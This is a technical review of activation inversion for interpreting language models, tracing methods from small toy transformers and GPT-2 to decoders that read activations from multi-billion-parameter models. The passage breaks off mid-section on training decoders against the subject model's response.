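# Scaling activation inversion from small transformers to frontier language models

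## How activation inversion works on small models

Activation inversion is a method for working out what information a language model carries at one point in its computation. The model under study, called the subject model, turns text into long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. The method trains a second model, called the decoder, to write texts that would produce nearly the same numbers in the subject model. If those texts are all about someone called John and have little else in common, the numbers probably encode "John" and not much more.

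In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to language models and tested it on four tasks. The smallest subject model was a two-layer network that adds three-digit numbers, and the largest was GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), a trained decoder produced texts that matched unseen activations more closely, on average, than the best matches from a search through 10 million tokens of existing text. The method is still easiest to judge on the small models, because other experiments could confirm or refute its readings there.

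### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model predicts the next token of a text. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in the two toy models below, a single character. The model first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length (32 in the smallest model here, 768 in GPT-2 small). The vector depends on the token and its position in the text.

The vectors then go through a stack of layers. These models are all transformers, in which each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds up information from them in proportion to the weights. A token "attends to" another when the weight is large. Only attention moves information from one token's vector to another's. The second part is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token's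 vector separately.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and the running total for a token is its residual stream. Write $x^{\text{pre}}$ for the residual stream as it enters a layer, $a^{j}$ for the output of head $j$ and $m$ for the output of the MLP. Then:

$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^{\text{pre}} + \sum_j a^{j}, \qquad x^{\text{post}} = x^{\text{mid}} + m$$

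After the last layer, the model converts the final token's residual stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. It assigns higher probabilities to tokens with higher logits.

An activation is any one of these vectors, taken at one token for one input. Its activation site is the place in the model it comes from, such as the output of one head or the residual stream after one MLP. The activation at a given site changes with the input, so the same head can carry a person's name in one sentence and almost nothing in another.

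### From one activation to a set of inputs

Researchers already had ways of studying activations, but each had limits. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from an activation, so it can detect only properties that researchers think to test for. Experiments that alter an activation and record the change in output show where information flows, but not what that information is.

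InversionView infers what an activation encodes from which changes to the input leave it unchanged. Suppose a model processes "John is on leave today" and one of its activations encodes only that the subject is John. That activation should stay the same if the sentence becomes "John has a cute dog", but change if John is replaced with Mary. The activation therefore encodes whatever the inputs that produce it have in common.

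In a real network, different inputs hardly ever land on exactly the same vector, so Huang and colleagues settle for near matches. Take a query input $\mathbf{x}^q$ and its activation $\mathbf{z}^q = f(\mathbf{x}^q)$, where $f$ stands for the subject model's computation up to the chosen site. Write $\mathbf{z} = f(\mathbf{x})$ for the activation that any input $\mathbf{x}$ produces at that site. The ε-preimage is then the set

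$$P_\epsilon(\mathbf{z}^q) = \{\, \mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{X} : D(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{z}^q) \le \epsilon \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the space of valid inputs, $D$ is a measure of distance and ε is a threshold the researcher picks. A text yields one activation per token at a given site, and it belongs to the set if any of these activations is within ε of the one being inverted.

For the two toy models the distance was normalised Euclidean, the straight-line distance between two vectors divided by the length of the query vector. The division matters because typical vector lengths differ from layer to layer. For the GPT-2 models it was cosine distance, which depends only on direction:

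$$D_{\text{Euclid}} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{z}^q \rVert_2}{\lVert \mathbf{z}^q \rVert_2}, \qquad D_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{z} \cdot \mathbf{z}^q}{\lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{z}^q \rVert}$$

The switch to cosine distance was practical, because a Euclidean threshold of 0.1 left some of GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activations with no samples. Raising the threshold to 0.4 produced samples for them, and in that task these supported the same interpretation as cosine distance at 0.1.

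Listing every member of the ε-preimage is impractical for all but tiny tasks, since the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, so Huang and colleagues trained a decoder to generate inputs instead. They ran relevant inputs through the subject model and stored triples of an activation, a label for its site, and the input that produced it. Given the activation and the label, the decoder learned to generate the input one token at a time. For the first three tasks, it was a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer. Six MLP layers processed the activation, and the decoder's heads could attend to the result as an extra token. Each task used one decoder for all the chosen sites, and each toy task took 100 million training triples.

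Training pushes the decoder to recover the exact input, so a perfect decoder might return only the original sentence, which is more exact than an interpreter wants. To get more varied samples, the researchers used temperatures between 0.5 and 2.0, since higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more probable. They also added random noise to some activations before decoding them, with a spread one tenth that of the activation's own values.

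The researchers then ran every sample through the subject model and measured the distance to the query activation at each token. They counted a sample as a member only if the smallest distance was at most ε. This check verifies the decoder's samples without relying on the decoder, but it cannot detect inputs that the decoder never proposes, so the set of samples may still be incomplete.

Looking at only the few closest samples is not enough either. In the addition model described below, one activation at the plus sign holds nothing that a later layer could plausibly use. The greatest distance between any two inputs at that site was 0.0184, so with ε at 0.1, every possible input is in the set. When the researchers replaced the activation with its average over the test set, the model's predictions barely changed. Yet its nearest neighbours nearly all shared their first two digits with the query,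 which, taken alone, would suggest that the activation encodes those digits.

### Counting letters, step by step

The counting model has two layers with one attention head each and vectors of 64 numbers. Its inputs are strings such as `vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:8`. The model has to predict the last character, which is the number of times the letter after the bar occurs before the bar. Each string contains three different letters, each occurring one to nine times. On strings held out from training, the model got 99.53% right.

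The attention weights show that, in the first layer, the target letter after the bar attends to its earlier occurrences, so the counting presumably happens there. Huang and colleagues then read the target letter's residual stream before and after that layer's MLP, for a query in which the target "g" occurred three times.

Before the MLP, every sample in the ε-preimage had "g" as its target, but the count of g's was imprecise. The closest sample had three g's, while two samples with four were closer than another sample with three. After the MLP, only inputs with three g's remained inside the threshold, and those with four had moved well outside it.

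For another query, with a count of seven, samples with a count of eight were about 0.065 away before the MLP, well within the threshold of 0.1. After the MLP, all the displayed samples with a count of seven were within 0.016, while the nearest with a count of eight was 0.158 away. Information about the count was therefore present at both sites, but the MLP moved neighbouring counts further apart, which makes them easier for the next layer to distinguish.

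In the second layer, the colon attends almost entirely to the target letter. Inverting the head's output at the colon produced samples that still had a count of three, but their targets were now "c", "m" and other letters. The output kept the count, which is all the model needs from here on, and lost most, but not all, of the information about the letter's identity. Attention weights alone would have shown the connection from the target letter to the colon, but not what information passes along it.

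How detailed an interpretation is depends on the threshold ε. For one activation at the colon, on a query with a count of five, a strict threshold gave samples with a count of five, a target of "m" or "t", and a length close to the query's. A looser threshold admitted other target letters, so the samples shared only the count and the rough length. The first sample with a different count appeared at a distance of 0.124. The two interpretations are compatible, but reporting only one of them involves a choice. The researchers acknowledge that they first looked at how the samples spread out, then picked the threshold that best summarised what they had seen.

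None of this proves that the model uses the count it has stored. For that the researchers turned to activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another run and measures how the output changes. They took an original string and made a contrast string by changing one character before the bar so that the count differed. The test has three runs:

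1. Run the original string and record the logit of the original count minus the logit of the contrast count.
2. Run the contrast string and store its activations.
3. Run the original string again with selected activations swapped for the stored ones, and record the same difference.

If a swapped activation carries the count, the difference shrinks or changes sign. The researchers swapped head outputs one at a time, keeping the earlier swaps in place, and credited each swap with the further change it caused. They did this once from the lowest layer up and once from the highest layer down.

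When the swaps started at the first layer, swapping the head output at the target letter produced the whole effect, and then swapping the second-layer head output at the colon added almost nothing. In the reverse order, the swap at the colon produced the whole effect and the swap at the target letter added nothing. Either swap is therefore enough by itself, as expected if the count travels along a single path from the target letter to the colon, which the samples had also suggested.

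Contrast strings that differ by one letter hold nearly everything else fixed, including the length. In a second round of patching, the researchers used random contrast strings with a different count and found three more influences on the answer. The first is the position of the target letter and the colon, which matters because longer strings tend to have higher counts. The second is the colon's first-layer head output, which carries rough information about length and letter frequencies. The third is the bar's first-layer head output, which sometimes holds an approximate count of one particular letter. The first interpretation was right that the model counts precisely, but the model also combines that count with a rough guess from cues like these.

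### Addition and names

The second toy model adds two three-digit numbers, written as in `B362+405=767E`, where B and E mark the beginning and end. It has two layers, four heads per layer and vectors of 32 numbers, and it answers 98.01% of unseen problems correctly. Huang and colleagues read the head outputs at the equals sign to trace how the model produces the first digit of the answer. In the first layer, three heads together encode the two hundreds digits. The fourth encodes the tens digits, from which the model gets the carry into the hundreds. Samples often had digits swapped between the two numbers, so these activations don't record which number came first.

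Reading the model's activations explained its failures as well as its successes. When the tens digits add up to nine, a carry from the ones place runs through the tens and into the hundreds, and the model has no reliable path for it. Every mistake the researchers examined was on a problem of this type. The model got 80.06% of these problems right in the test set, where guessing would give 50%, so some information about the ones place does get through. These problems make up a tenth of the total, so an error rate of about 20% on them accounts for the 2% that the model gets wrong overall.

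Patching supported the rest of the connections in the researchers' diagrams. Across all the answer digits, the largest effect from any activation they had left out was 5.92% of the total.

In the addition task, activation inversion also revealed information that was not apparent from the attention weights. On one input, a first-layer head attended almost entirely to a single tens digit, an 8, but the other tens digit was at least 4 in all the samples. A smaller digit there would have changed the attention pattern, so the lack of attention to that digit gave information about its value. The researchers tested this by writing inputs with smaller digits by hand, and those inputs produced very different activations.

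GPT-2 small was the first subject model trained on ordinary text rather than a toy task. Wang and colleagues, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), had already worked out how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads and inferred each head's role through purpose-built experiments. Huang and colleagues trained a decoder of the same two-layer design on templated sentences and used it to read all 26 heads, so they could check its output against the roles Wang and colleagues had inferred.

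Wang and colleagues had identified one head as copying the correct name. Samples taken for that head at the final "to" varied in most respects but kept Justin as the recipient. Another head's samples used many different names but always put the repeated name before the other one, so that head carries the order of the names, not their identity. Wang and colleagues needed specially constructed datasets to separate those two kinds of information.

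The readings differed from the earlier account for only 3 heads. Wang and colleagues had shown where two of them attend and guessed that they pass on the position of a repeated name, but the samples suggested that they pass on the name itself. The samples showed almost no information in the third head, although the earlier experiments had shown that it affects the output.

That third case shows a limit of the method. The decoder was trained only on sentences of this one form. If the head's role is to detect that a sentence has this form, every possible sample shares the property, and comparing samples cannot show it. Huang and colleagues raise this possibility. The choice of $\mathcal{X}$, the space of valid inputs, therefore limits what a reading can reveal.

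Some evidence suggests the method is still worth using, because a popular shortcut fails on some heads. The shortcut multiplies a head's output by the matrix that produces the model's logits, to find which words the head promotes. The right name was among the 30 most promoted words in 99.5% of 1,000 sentences for the name-copying head, but in none of them for six heads that pass a name on to other heads.

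### The GPT-2 XL test

The last case study was a feasibility test, and Huang and colleagues did not attempt a full account of the computation. GPT-2 XL had to complete factual statements such as "LGA 775 is created by" (the answer is Intel). The setup differed from the earlier tasks in two ways.

A two-layer decoder had been enough so far, but GPT-2 XL required one with some knowledge of the world. An activation in GPT-2 XL might encode something like "Czech-related", and a decoder can only show this by writing about several different Czech subjects. The researchers therefore built the decoder on GPT-2 Medium, a pretrained model with 24 layers.

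In preliminary experiments, the researchers found that limited computing power forced them to restrict the number of sites, because each extra one makes the mapping from activations to inputs harder to learn. They scored attention heads by how much each contributed to the residual stream at the last token of about 1,000 facts that the model knew, and kept the 25 in the upper half of the network that contributed most often. They also trained only on text where a head was active. Heads in the upper layers often put most of their attention on the first token of the text and pass on nothing, and a decoder trained on these empty outputs learns to ignore the activation.

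| Task | Subject model | Decoder | Sites | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-digit addition | 2 layers, 4 heads each | 2 layers | 13 | 11.4% |
| Letter counting | 2 layers, 1 head each | 2 layers | 9 | 32.3% |
| Name completion | GPT-2 small | 2 layers | 157 | 42.0% |
| Factual recall | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 Medium, 24 layers | 25 | 64.0% |

The rejection rate is the share of a decoder's samples that fall outside the ε-preimage. The figures in the table are averages over sites at the end of training, with a temperature of 1. Excluding the two toy models, the rates rise with the size of the subject model, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for the table to serve as a scaling curve. High rejection mostly just wastes samples, since the forward pass filters out the bad ones. A shortage of close samples is a bigger problem. In GPT-2 XL, too few diverse samples fell within a cosine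 distance of 0.1, so the researchers relaxed ε to 0.25, which gives coarser readings. They could not tell whether close neighbours were scarce or the decoder had failed to find them.

The samples were still readable. For some heads, the samples shared the relation in the sentence, such as "developed by". For others, they shared something about the subject, such as "Nokia" or a Czech connection. For a third group, they shared one or the other depending on the input. In slides for a talk on the work, Huang and colleagues warn that the samples often contain factual errors. Such samples are still useful, because even a false sentence about a Czech city is evidence that the activation encodes something Czech.

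Heads that carried information about the subject tended to carry its most prominent attribute, whether or not the sentence asked for it. On a sentence about Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian political economist, one head's samples shared the topic of economics, and another's shared languages and nationalities from around Austria. Geva and colleagues' *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found evidence that the model looks up the specific attribute that the sentence requests. Huang and colleagues suggest a simpler mechanism that could explain the same evidence. In their account, some heads promote whatever goes with LGA 775, others promote whatever goes with "created by", and the model answers Intel because both groups promote it. They read only 25 heads, so they leave both mechanisms open and caution against strong conclusions.

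The most persuasive reading in this case study anticipated an error that GPT-2 XL makes. One activation, the output of a single head, appeared to encode a link with Canada. Its ε-preimage included "York University", which is in Toronto, and excluded "University of York", which is in England, but it also included "U of York". The researchers therefore gave the model the prompt "U of York is located in", and its top twelve predictions included Toronto, Canada and Scarborough, with London last. When the prompt used the full name, the predictions included England and Yorkshire. This is a single example, though, and the researchers ran no patching experiments on GPT-2 XL to test the other readings.

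### What the authors leave open

Huang and colleagues list several limits of their method. The decoder is a black box, and it has to train on relevant inputs, as the third disputed head in GPT-2 small illustrates. It can also miss part of an ε-preimage, and the only general way to test for this is to write counterexamples to a proposed interpretation and measure their distance.

Reading the samples also takes a lot of work. Someone has to look at dozens of them for many queries at each site and decide what they share. Even for the addition model, which has only two layers, the summary covers 12 sites at four points in the answer, and many of the entries split into cases.

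The distance measure is crude because both versions treat every dimension of an activation alike. The later layers of a subject model may respond strongly to a small change in one direction and hardly at all to a large change in another. Two inputs can therefore count as close despite a difference that strongly affects those layers, or as far apart because of a difference that has little effect on them.

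The authors expect that larger models will need advances in "localizing behavior to a tractable number of components of interest". Wang and colleagues had already listed the heads to read in GPT-2 small, and an importance score had cut the candidates in GPT-2 XL to 25. For a larger model and a less familiar behaviour, someone would first have to produce such a list.

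## Conditioning a decoder on activations from billion-parameter models

In language models with tens of billions of parameters, an activation can have several thousand dimensions, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. The extra dimensions make it harder to find inputs that produce similar activations. Researchers have tried several ways of feeding these larger activations to a decoder, and have tested whether the decoder has to be as large as the subject model.

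### Why random inputs fail

In principle, a researcher could invert an activation without a decoder by running random texts through the subject model and keeping those whose activations are close enough to the target. Luo, Zhou and Dong (2025) argue in *InverseScope* that this is infeasible for a large model, because the chance of landing near the target activation shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions.

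Random directions show how fast it shrinks. Fix one direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, pick another at random, and call their cosine similarity $c$. Its average is 0. The squares of a unit vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and on average each has an equal share, so the average of $c^2$ is $1/d$. The standard deviation and the probability density of $c$ are then

$$\sigma_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p(c) \propto (1 - c^2)^{(d-3)/2}$$

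The standard deviation of the cosine similarity between two random vectors is about 0.18 in 32 dimensions, 0.036 in 768 and 0.014 in 5,120. Huang and colleagues used a cosine distance threshold of 0.1 for GPT-2 small, which requires a similarity of at least 0.9. In 5,120 dimensions, that is 64 standard deviations above the average. Each extra dimension multiplies the chance of reaching 0.9 by about 0.44, so the chance falls from roughly one in two trillion in 32 dimensions to less than one in $10^{1800}$ in 5,120.

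Real activations are less evenly spread than random directions. Activations from the same layer share a component that makes even unrelated texts look similar, so *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* subtracts a fixed average activation from both vectors before comparing them. Texts with the same topic or sentence pattern can also produce similar activations. The plus sign in the addition model is an extreme case, because every possible input counts as a near match there. The odds for random directions therefore overstate the difficulty of finding a near match, and the real odds can't be calculated from the number of dimensions alone.

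Searching existing text works better than it would if activations were random directions, but it improves slowly with more text. For the 27-billion-parameter subject model in that paper, each doubling of the text searched raised the similarity of the best match by about 0.025, so searching ten times as much text would add only about 0.08.

### Getting the activation into the decoder

Language models normally take tokens as input, so a decoder needs a way to take in an activation vector from another model. InversionView's decoder attends to the activation as one extra token. Each attention head's weights add up to one, so any weight a head puts on the tokens already generated leaves less for the activation.

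Luo and colleagues gave the activation a separate route. They added what they call control layers to an ordinary transformer. For the $i$-th token of the text written so far, the control layer at layer $\ell$ computes

$$q_\ell^{(i)} = Q_\ell h_\ell^{(i)} + \bar{q}_\ell, \qquad k_\ell = K_\ell \hat{z} + \bar{k}_\ell, \qquad v_\ell = V_\ell \hat{z} + \bar{v}_\ell$$

$$\omega_\ell^{(i)} = \tanh\!\left(q_\ell^{(i)} \cdot k_\ell\right), \qquad \text{Control}_\ell\!\left(h_\ell^{(i)}, \hat{z}\right) = \omega_\ell^{(i)} v_\ell$$

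Here $h_\ell^{(i)}$ is the decoder's vector for that token and $\hat{z}$ is the activation to invert. The matrices $Q_\ell$, $K_\ell$ and $V_\ell$ and the offsets with bars are learned. The query $q$ depends on the text so far, while the key $k$ and the value $v$ depend only on the activation. The product of query and key sets the weight $\omega$, which determines how much of the value reaches the decoder at that token.

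Ordinary attention would not work here because it uses a function called softmax, which rescales the weights to add up to one. With only one activation to attend to, the weight would always be one, and every token would receive the same information. The tanh function instead returns a number between −1 and 1, so the decoder can draw heavily on the activation when it writes a name, for example, and hardly at all when it writes "went to the". Luo and colleagues used 32 of these control heads and set the value matrices to zero at the start, so the activation had no effect until training changed them. They found that this made training more stable.

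A different approach uses a small network, called an adapter, that learns to translate the activation into several soft tokens. These are vectors that the decoder reads as if they were words, although they match no word in its vocabulary. *Rep2Text* (2025), which reconstructs a text from the activation of a single token, used an adapter of this kind. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) used a later design from the same research group. Its adapter first turns the activation into eight vectors. A set of 64 learned queries then attends to those vectors and produces 64 soft tokens. The intermediate step avoids the same problem as the tanh function does, because 64 queries attending to a single vector would all retrieve the same thing. After the soft tokens, the decoder reads a fixed instruction, "What does this representation encode?", and writes its reconstruction.

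Using more soft tokens doesn't necessarily help. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), by Zhao, He and four co-authors, compared simpler adapters that produced 8, 16, 64 or 128 soft tokens for texts of up to 64 tokens. The prediction error on held-out data was almost the same with 8, 16 and 64 soft tokens (1.683, 1.692 and 1.688) and higher with 128 (1.741). An adapter with learned queries had a lower error of 1.639.

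The 27-billion-parameter decoder in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction* needs no adapter. It starts as a copy of the subject model, so its vectors have the same length and initially the same meaning. The decoder's prompt contains a placeholder token. After the decoder's second layer, the method adds the activation $v$ to the placeholder's residual stream $r$:

$$r' = r + \lVert r \rVert_2 \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert_2}$$

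The scaling makes the added vector as long as the one already at the placeholder. Without it, an activation from a deep layer, where vectors can be much longer, might leave the placeholder's vector with little effect on the sum. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the sum is at 45 degrees to each. The formula discards the activation's length, which doesn't matter when success is measured by cosine similarity. It also works for any direction of the right dimension, including directions that no text has produced.

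### One decoder for many sites

Training a separate decoder for each site would take too much compute, so one decoder has to handle activations from sites that may encode the same information differently. Huang and colleagues gave their decoder a label for the site. Luo and colleagues gave each site a linear projection, a matrix that converts its activations into a shared format. If two heads encode the name "John" in different directions, their projections can align these directions before the activations reach the shared part of the decoder.

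The projections get large in bigger models. Each is a square matrix with one row per activation dimension, so each site needs about 590,000 weights for GPT-2 small and 26 million for a subject model with 5,120 dimensions. Adapters have a similar drawback, since *Universal Activation Verbalizer* needs a new one for every subject model and layer, and lists this as a limitation for studies that cover many layers. The 27-billion-parameter decoder avoids the problem by reading only layer 42.

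### Stopping the decoder from copying

A decoder trained to recover the exact input can do well by memorising which text goes with each activation. Luo and colleagues found that their decoder tended to do this, and they prevented it by adding random noise to the activations during training.

This works because, when two sentences have nearly identical activations, adding noise means that training pairs much the same vector sometimes with one sentence and sometimes with the other. The vector isn't enough to determine which is correct, so the decoder learns to give some probability to both.

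The amount of noise determines how similar two activations must be for this to happen. Luo and colleagues replace the sharp boundary of the ε-preimage with a weighting that can fall off gradually:

$$P(x; \hat{z}) \propto k\big(d(z(x), \hat{z})\big), \qquad k(d) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\epsilon^2}\right)$$

Here $z(x)$ is the activation that input $x$ produces and $d$ is the distance measure. The noise $r$ is drawn with probability proportional to $k(d(\hat{z} + r, \hat{z}))$, so the chance that it moves another input's activation onto $\hat{z}$ is proportional to the weight that input should have. A decoder that fits the noisy data perfectly will therefore sample from $P(x; \hat{z})$ when it receives the clean activation.

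The rule doesn't define a usable distribution under cosine distance, which ignores length. Noise could make an activation a thousand times longer without changing the distance. Luo and colleagues keep the length of each noisy activation within 10% of the original. A wider range would add variation to the training data and make the decoder harder to train.

They also split the training into two stages. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 small on a task's inputs, without activations, so that it learned what a valid input looks like. They then froze those weights and trained only the control layers and site projections. The frozen part could already write a plausible sentence, so the new layers only had to learn how an activation narrows down the possible inputs. For the name-completion task, they trained on 100,000 of the roughly 3 million sentences the templates allow.

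The resulting decoder found information that the task doesn't require. Head L9H3 in GPT-2 small had no clear connection to either name in "After John and Mary went to the store, Mary give a drink to". Luo and colleagues show nine samples within a cosine distance of 0.1 of its activation. The names and places vary, but every sample mentions a drink. The head therefore passes on what Mary is giving, even though this isn't needed to predict who receives it.

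### InverseScope against InversionView

Luo and colleagues compared the two methods on sentences of this kind, across all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. According to the 2025 versions of their paper, the average rejection rate was 10.2% with InversionView and 3.5% with InverseScope. In the worst case, it was 60.5% with InversionView and 31.7% with InverseScope.

On average, the same number of samples yields only about 7% more usable ones. In the worst case, it yields about 73% more. The worst-case gain matters for larger models if difficult activations are more common there, as Luo and colleagues expect.

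The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain is due to the control layers. InversionView's decoder trains without noise, so Luo and colleagues followed its original procedure and added noise to the activations during sampling. They trained their own decoder with noise instead. This difference in when noise was added may explain some of the difference in rejection rates.

The rejection rates are also hard to compare across papers. Huang and colleagues had reported a much higher average for InversionView on the same task, 42.0%, but over a different set of sites and with different sampling settings. A low rate isn't always good, because a decoder that copied the original input every time would have a rejection rate of zero but reveal nothing about what the activation leaves out.

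Luo and colleagues also applied their method to larger models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the June 2025 version of their paper. The largest subject model in the September 2025 version is LLaMA-2-7B, which they studied alongside Gemma-2-2B on a translation task. Each prompt gives three word pairs, such as English words with their French equivalents, followed by a fourth word for the model to translate.

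The feature consistency rate measures how often samples keep a chosen property of the original prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, the output of the attention layers began to show the translation task, such as English to French, at around layer 13. The word to translate became clear only from about layer 16.

A patching experiment supports this reading. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel et al., 2023) had shown that an activation from a prompt with examples can make the model perform the same task on a new word in a prompt without examples. In Gemma-2-2B, this worked for layers 13 to 15. At later layers, the transplanted activation instead made the model give the answer to the prompt with examples. LLaMA-2-7B showed the same pattern about one layer earlier.

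These experiments increased the size of the subject model but not the variety of text. Every decoder used GPT-2 small as its backbone and was trained on inputs for only one task. Luo and colleagues report that the method was reliable only for inputs of a few dozen tokens.

The July 2026 version of *InverseScope* extends its claims, in its abstract, to subject models of up to 14 billion parameters and to inputs unlike those in the training data. The abstract gives no rejection rates for either, so the 3.5% average applies only to GPT-2 small and one type of sentence.

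### How large the decoder has to be

GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, so Luo and colleagues had already decoded activations from a model more than 50 times larger than their decoder. But template sentences require little world knowledge, unlike the factual statements for which Huang and colleagues needed a larger decoder.

Zhao and colleagues tested decoders of different sizes on more varied texts of at most 64 tokens, including news, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and requests to chatbots. The subject models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each decoder's task was to reconstruct the whole text from the last token's residual stream at one layer.

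Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored each reconstruction. It first used the reconstruction, without the original text, to answer one question about the gist of the original and one about a detail. It then graded each answer against the original. The table gives the average grade over both questions for 1,560 test texts, rescaled to 0–1. "Preference training" means training the decoder to favour its better reconstructions over its worse ones.

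| Subject model | Decoder | Reconstruction training only | One round of preference training | Four or five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.348 | 0.409 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.458 | 0.511 | 0.608 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.325 | 0.410 | 0.520 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-4B | 0.411 | 0.503 | 0.638 |
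| Mistral-Small-24B | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.473 | 0.523 | 0.587 |

The 4-billion-parameter decoder eventually outperformed both subject models at decoding their own activations. Larger decoders still did better when the amount of training was the same. In a separate comparison, Zhao and colleagues used four decoders on the same Llama activations. Scores rose steadily with decoder size, from 0.6 billion to 24 billion parameters, both before preference training and after one round of it. The best decoder for Llama's activations was therefore Mistral, a larger model from another family, rather than Llama itself.

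The smaller decoder's lead after several rounds is less certain than the scores suggest. Qwen3-32B supplied most of the training signal and the final grades, so the decoders may have learned to suit that grader. The extra rounds also made the outputs repetitive. At least half of the four-word sequences were repeats in 56% of the texts that Mistral wrote from its own activations, compared with 30% of those that the smaller decoder wrote from Mistral's activations. Part of the gap in scores may reflect how badly each decoder's writing deteriorated.

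Training made a much larger difference than size. Zhao and colleagues also tested Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods that insert an activation into a copy of the subject model, without further training, and ask it a question. On Llama, they scored 0.027 and 0.120. Three methods that train a copy of Llama to answer such questions scored between 0.423 and 0.492. Those three differ in what they train and how, as well as in how they insert the activation, so the scores don't show which way of inserting it is best.

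A small decoder also did well in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026). They trained both Llama-3.1-8B and T5-Base, an older and far smaller model, to reconstruct text from a single Llama-3.1-8B activation. They then asked Llama factual questions about each reconstruction. It answered more of them correctly from T5-Base's reconstructions than from the trained Llama's in four of six categories, did worse in one and tied in the other. For questions about a country's currency, the accuracy was 44% with T5-Base and 23% with Llama. T5-Base has a separate component for reading its input, and Li and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models of this type may be better at inversion.

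### Reading one family of models with another

Activations from another model family can differ from the decoder's own in how they represent concepts as well as in size. Two models can represent "Paris" with entirely different directions. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses an adapter to do most of the translation. The first stage of training keeps the decoder frozen and trains the adapter to produce soft tokens from which the decoder can reconstruct the source text. The second stage trains the adapter and a small set of extra weights in the decoder to answer questions about the text.

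With Qwen3-4B as the decoder, this worked about equally well for subject models from three other families, as measured by BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer.

- Gemma-3-4B: 0.354
- Gemma-3-12B: 0.355
- Llama-3.1-8B: 0.369
- Yi-1.5-34B: 0.377

The largest subject model's activations were the easiest to decode, so size alone doesn't make decoding harder. Using Llama to decode its own activations gave a score of 0.379, only slightly higher than the 0.369 with Qwen3-4B as the decoder. Larger Qwen decoders gave uneven gains on Llama's activations, with scores of 0.323 at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.369 at 4 billion, 0.368 at 8 billion and 0.388 at 14 billion.

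The decoder's extra weights can also be reused for a different subject model. When Zhao, He and their co-authors kept the weights trained on Qwen3-4B's activations and trained only a new adapter for Llama's, the score was 0.346, compared with 0.369 for full training. Reusing Llama's weights for Qwen3-4B made almost no difference (0.347 against 0.344).

Li and colleagues trained Ministral-8B to answer questions from Llama-3.1-8B's activations, with no adapter in between. Ministral's accuracy on currencies was 0%, compared with 79% for a copy of Llama trained in the same way. Across all six categories, Ministral averaged 8% and the Llama copy averaged 64%. The two models are about the same size, so decoder size can't explain the gap.

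The missing adapter is a plausible explanation. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, skipping the first training stage, in which the adapter learns to reconstruct text, lowered every measure of answer quality. But the two studies also used different training data and different tests. Li and colleagues tested their decoder on a kind of question it hadn't trained on, which makes their test harder.

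### How recovery changes with depth

Zhao and colleagues repeated their reconstruction test at six layers in each subject model, ranging from layer 3 to 31 in Llama and from layer 4 to 39 in Mistral. Recovery was poor in the early layers and generally improved with depth, whether the decoder was the subject model or Qwen3-4B. This is expected because the decoder receives only the last token's residual stream, where information about the rest of the text accumulates layer by layer.

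The best layer depends on the text. Scores for short emotional messages levelled off by the middle layers. Scores for news and scientific text kept improving towards the final layers, especially on questions of detail. Wikipedia text was among the hardest to recover at every depth. Preference training reduced recovery of details from Wikipedia text at Llama's final layer when Llama decoded its own activations. Outputs that collapsed into repetition accounted for about 70% of that loss.

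The best layer to read from also depends on the method. Activation Oracles, a method that trains a copy of the subject model to answer questions, did best at intermediate layers and got worse at Llama's last layer. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, scores for Qwen3-4B's activations peaked in the middle to late layers. Li and colleagues used only Llama's first 15 layers because using all the layers had given worse results in early experiments.

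A decoder can work correctly and still score low at an early layer. If the last token's activation at layer 3 encodes little beyond that token, the correct ε-preimage contains many different texts that end with it, and most of them would score badly as reconstructions. Running the decoder's texts back through the subject model would help to show whether the decoder failed or the activation lacked the information. If the texts' activations are close to the original, the decoder succeeded and the activation probably didn't encode the missing information. Zhao and colleagues' scores can't distinguish these cases, because they measure how well each reconstruction matches the source text, not the activation.

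## Training the decoder on the subject model's response

The decoders described so far were trained mainly to recover the text behind each activation. Comparing a decoder's text with the source text is a questionable way to train it, as well as to grade it, because any text that produces nearly the same activation would serve an interpreter just as well. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, by De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, instead runs the decoder's text through the subject model and rewards the decoder based on how closely the resulting activation matches the target.

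### Why copying is the wrong target

If an activation encodes only that the subject is John, a sentence about John's dog is as good a sample as the original "John is on leave today". Ordinary training still pushes the decoder away from it, because the loss depends only on the probability $\pi$ that the decoder gives to each token of the source text $x$:

$$L = -\sum_i \log \pi(x_i \mid x_{<i}, v)$$

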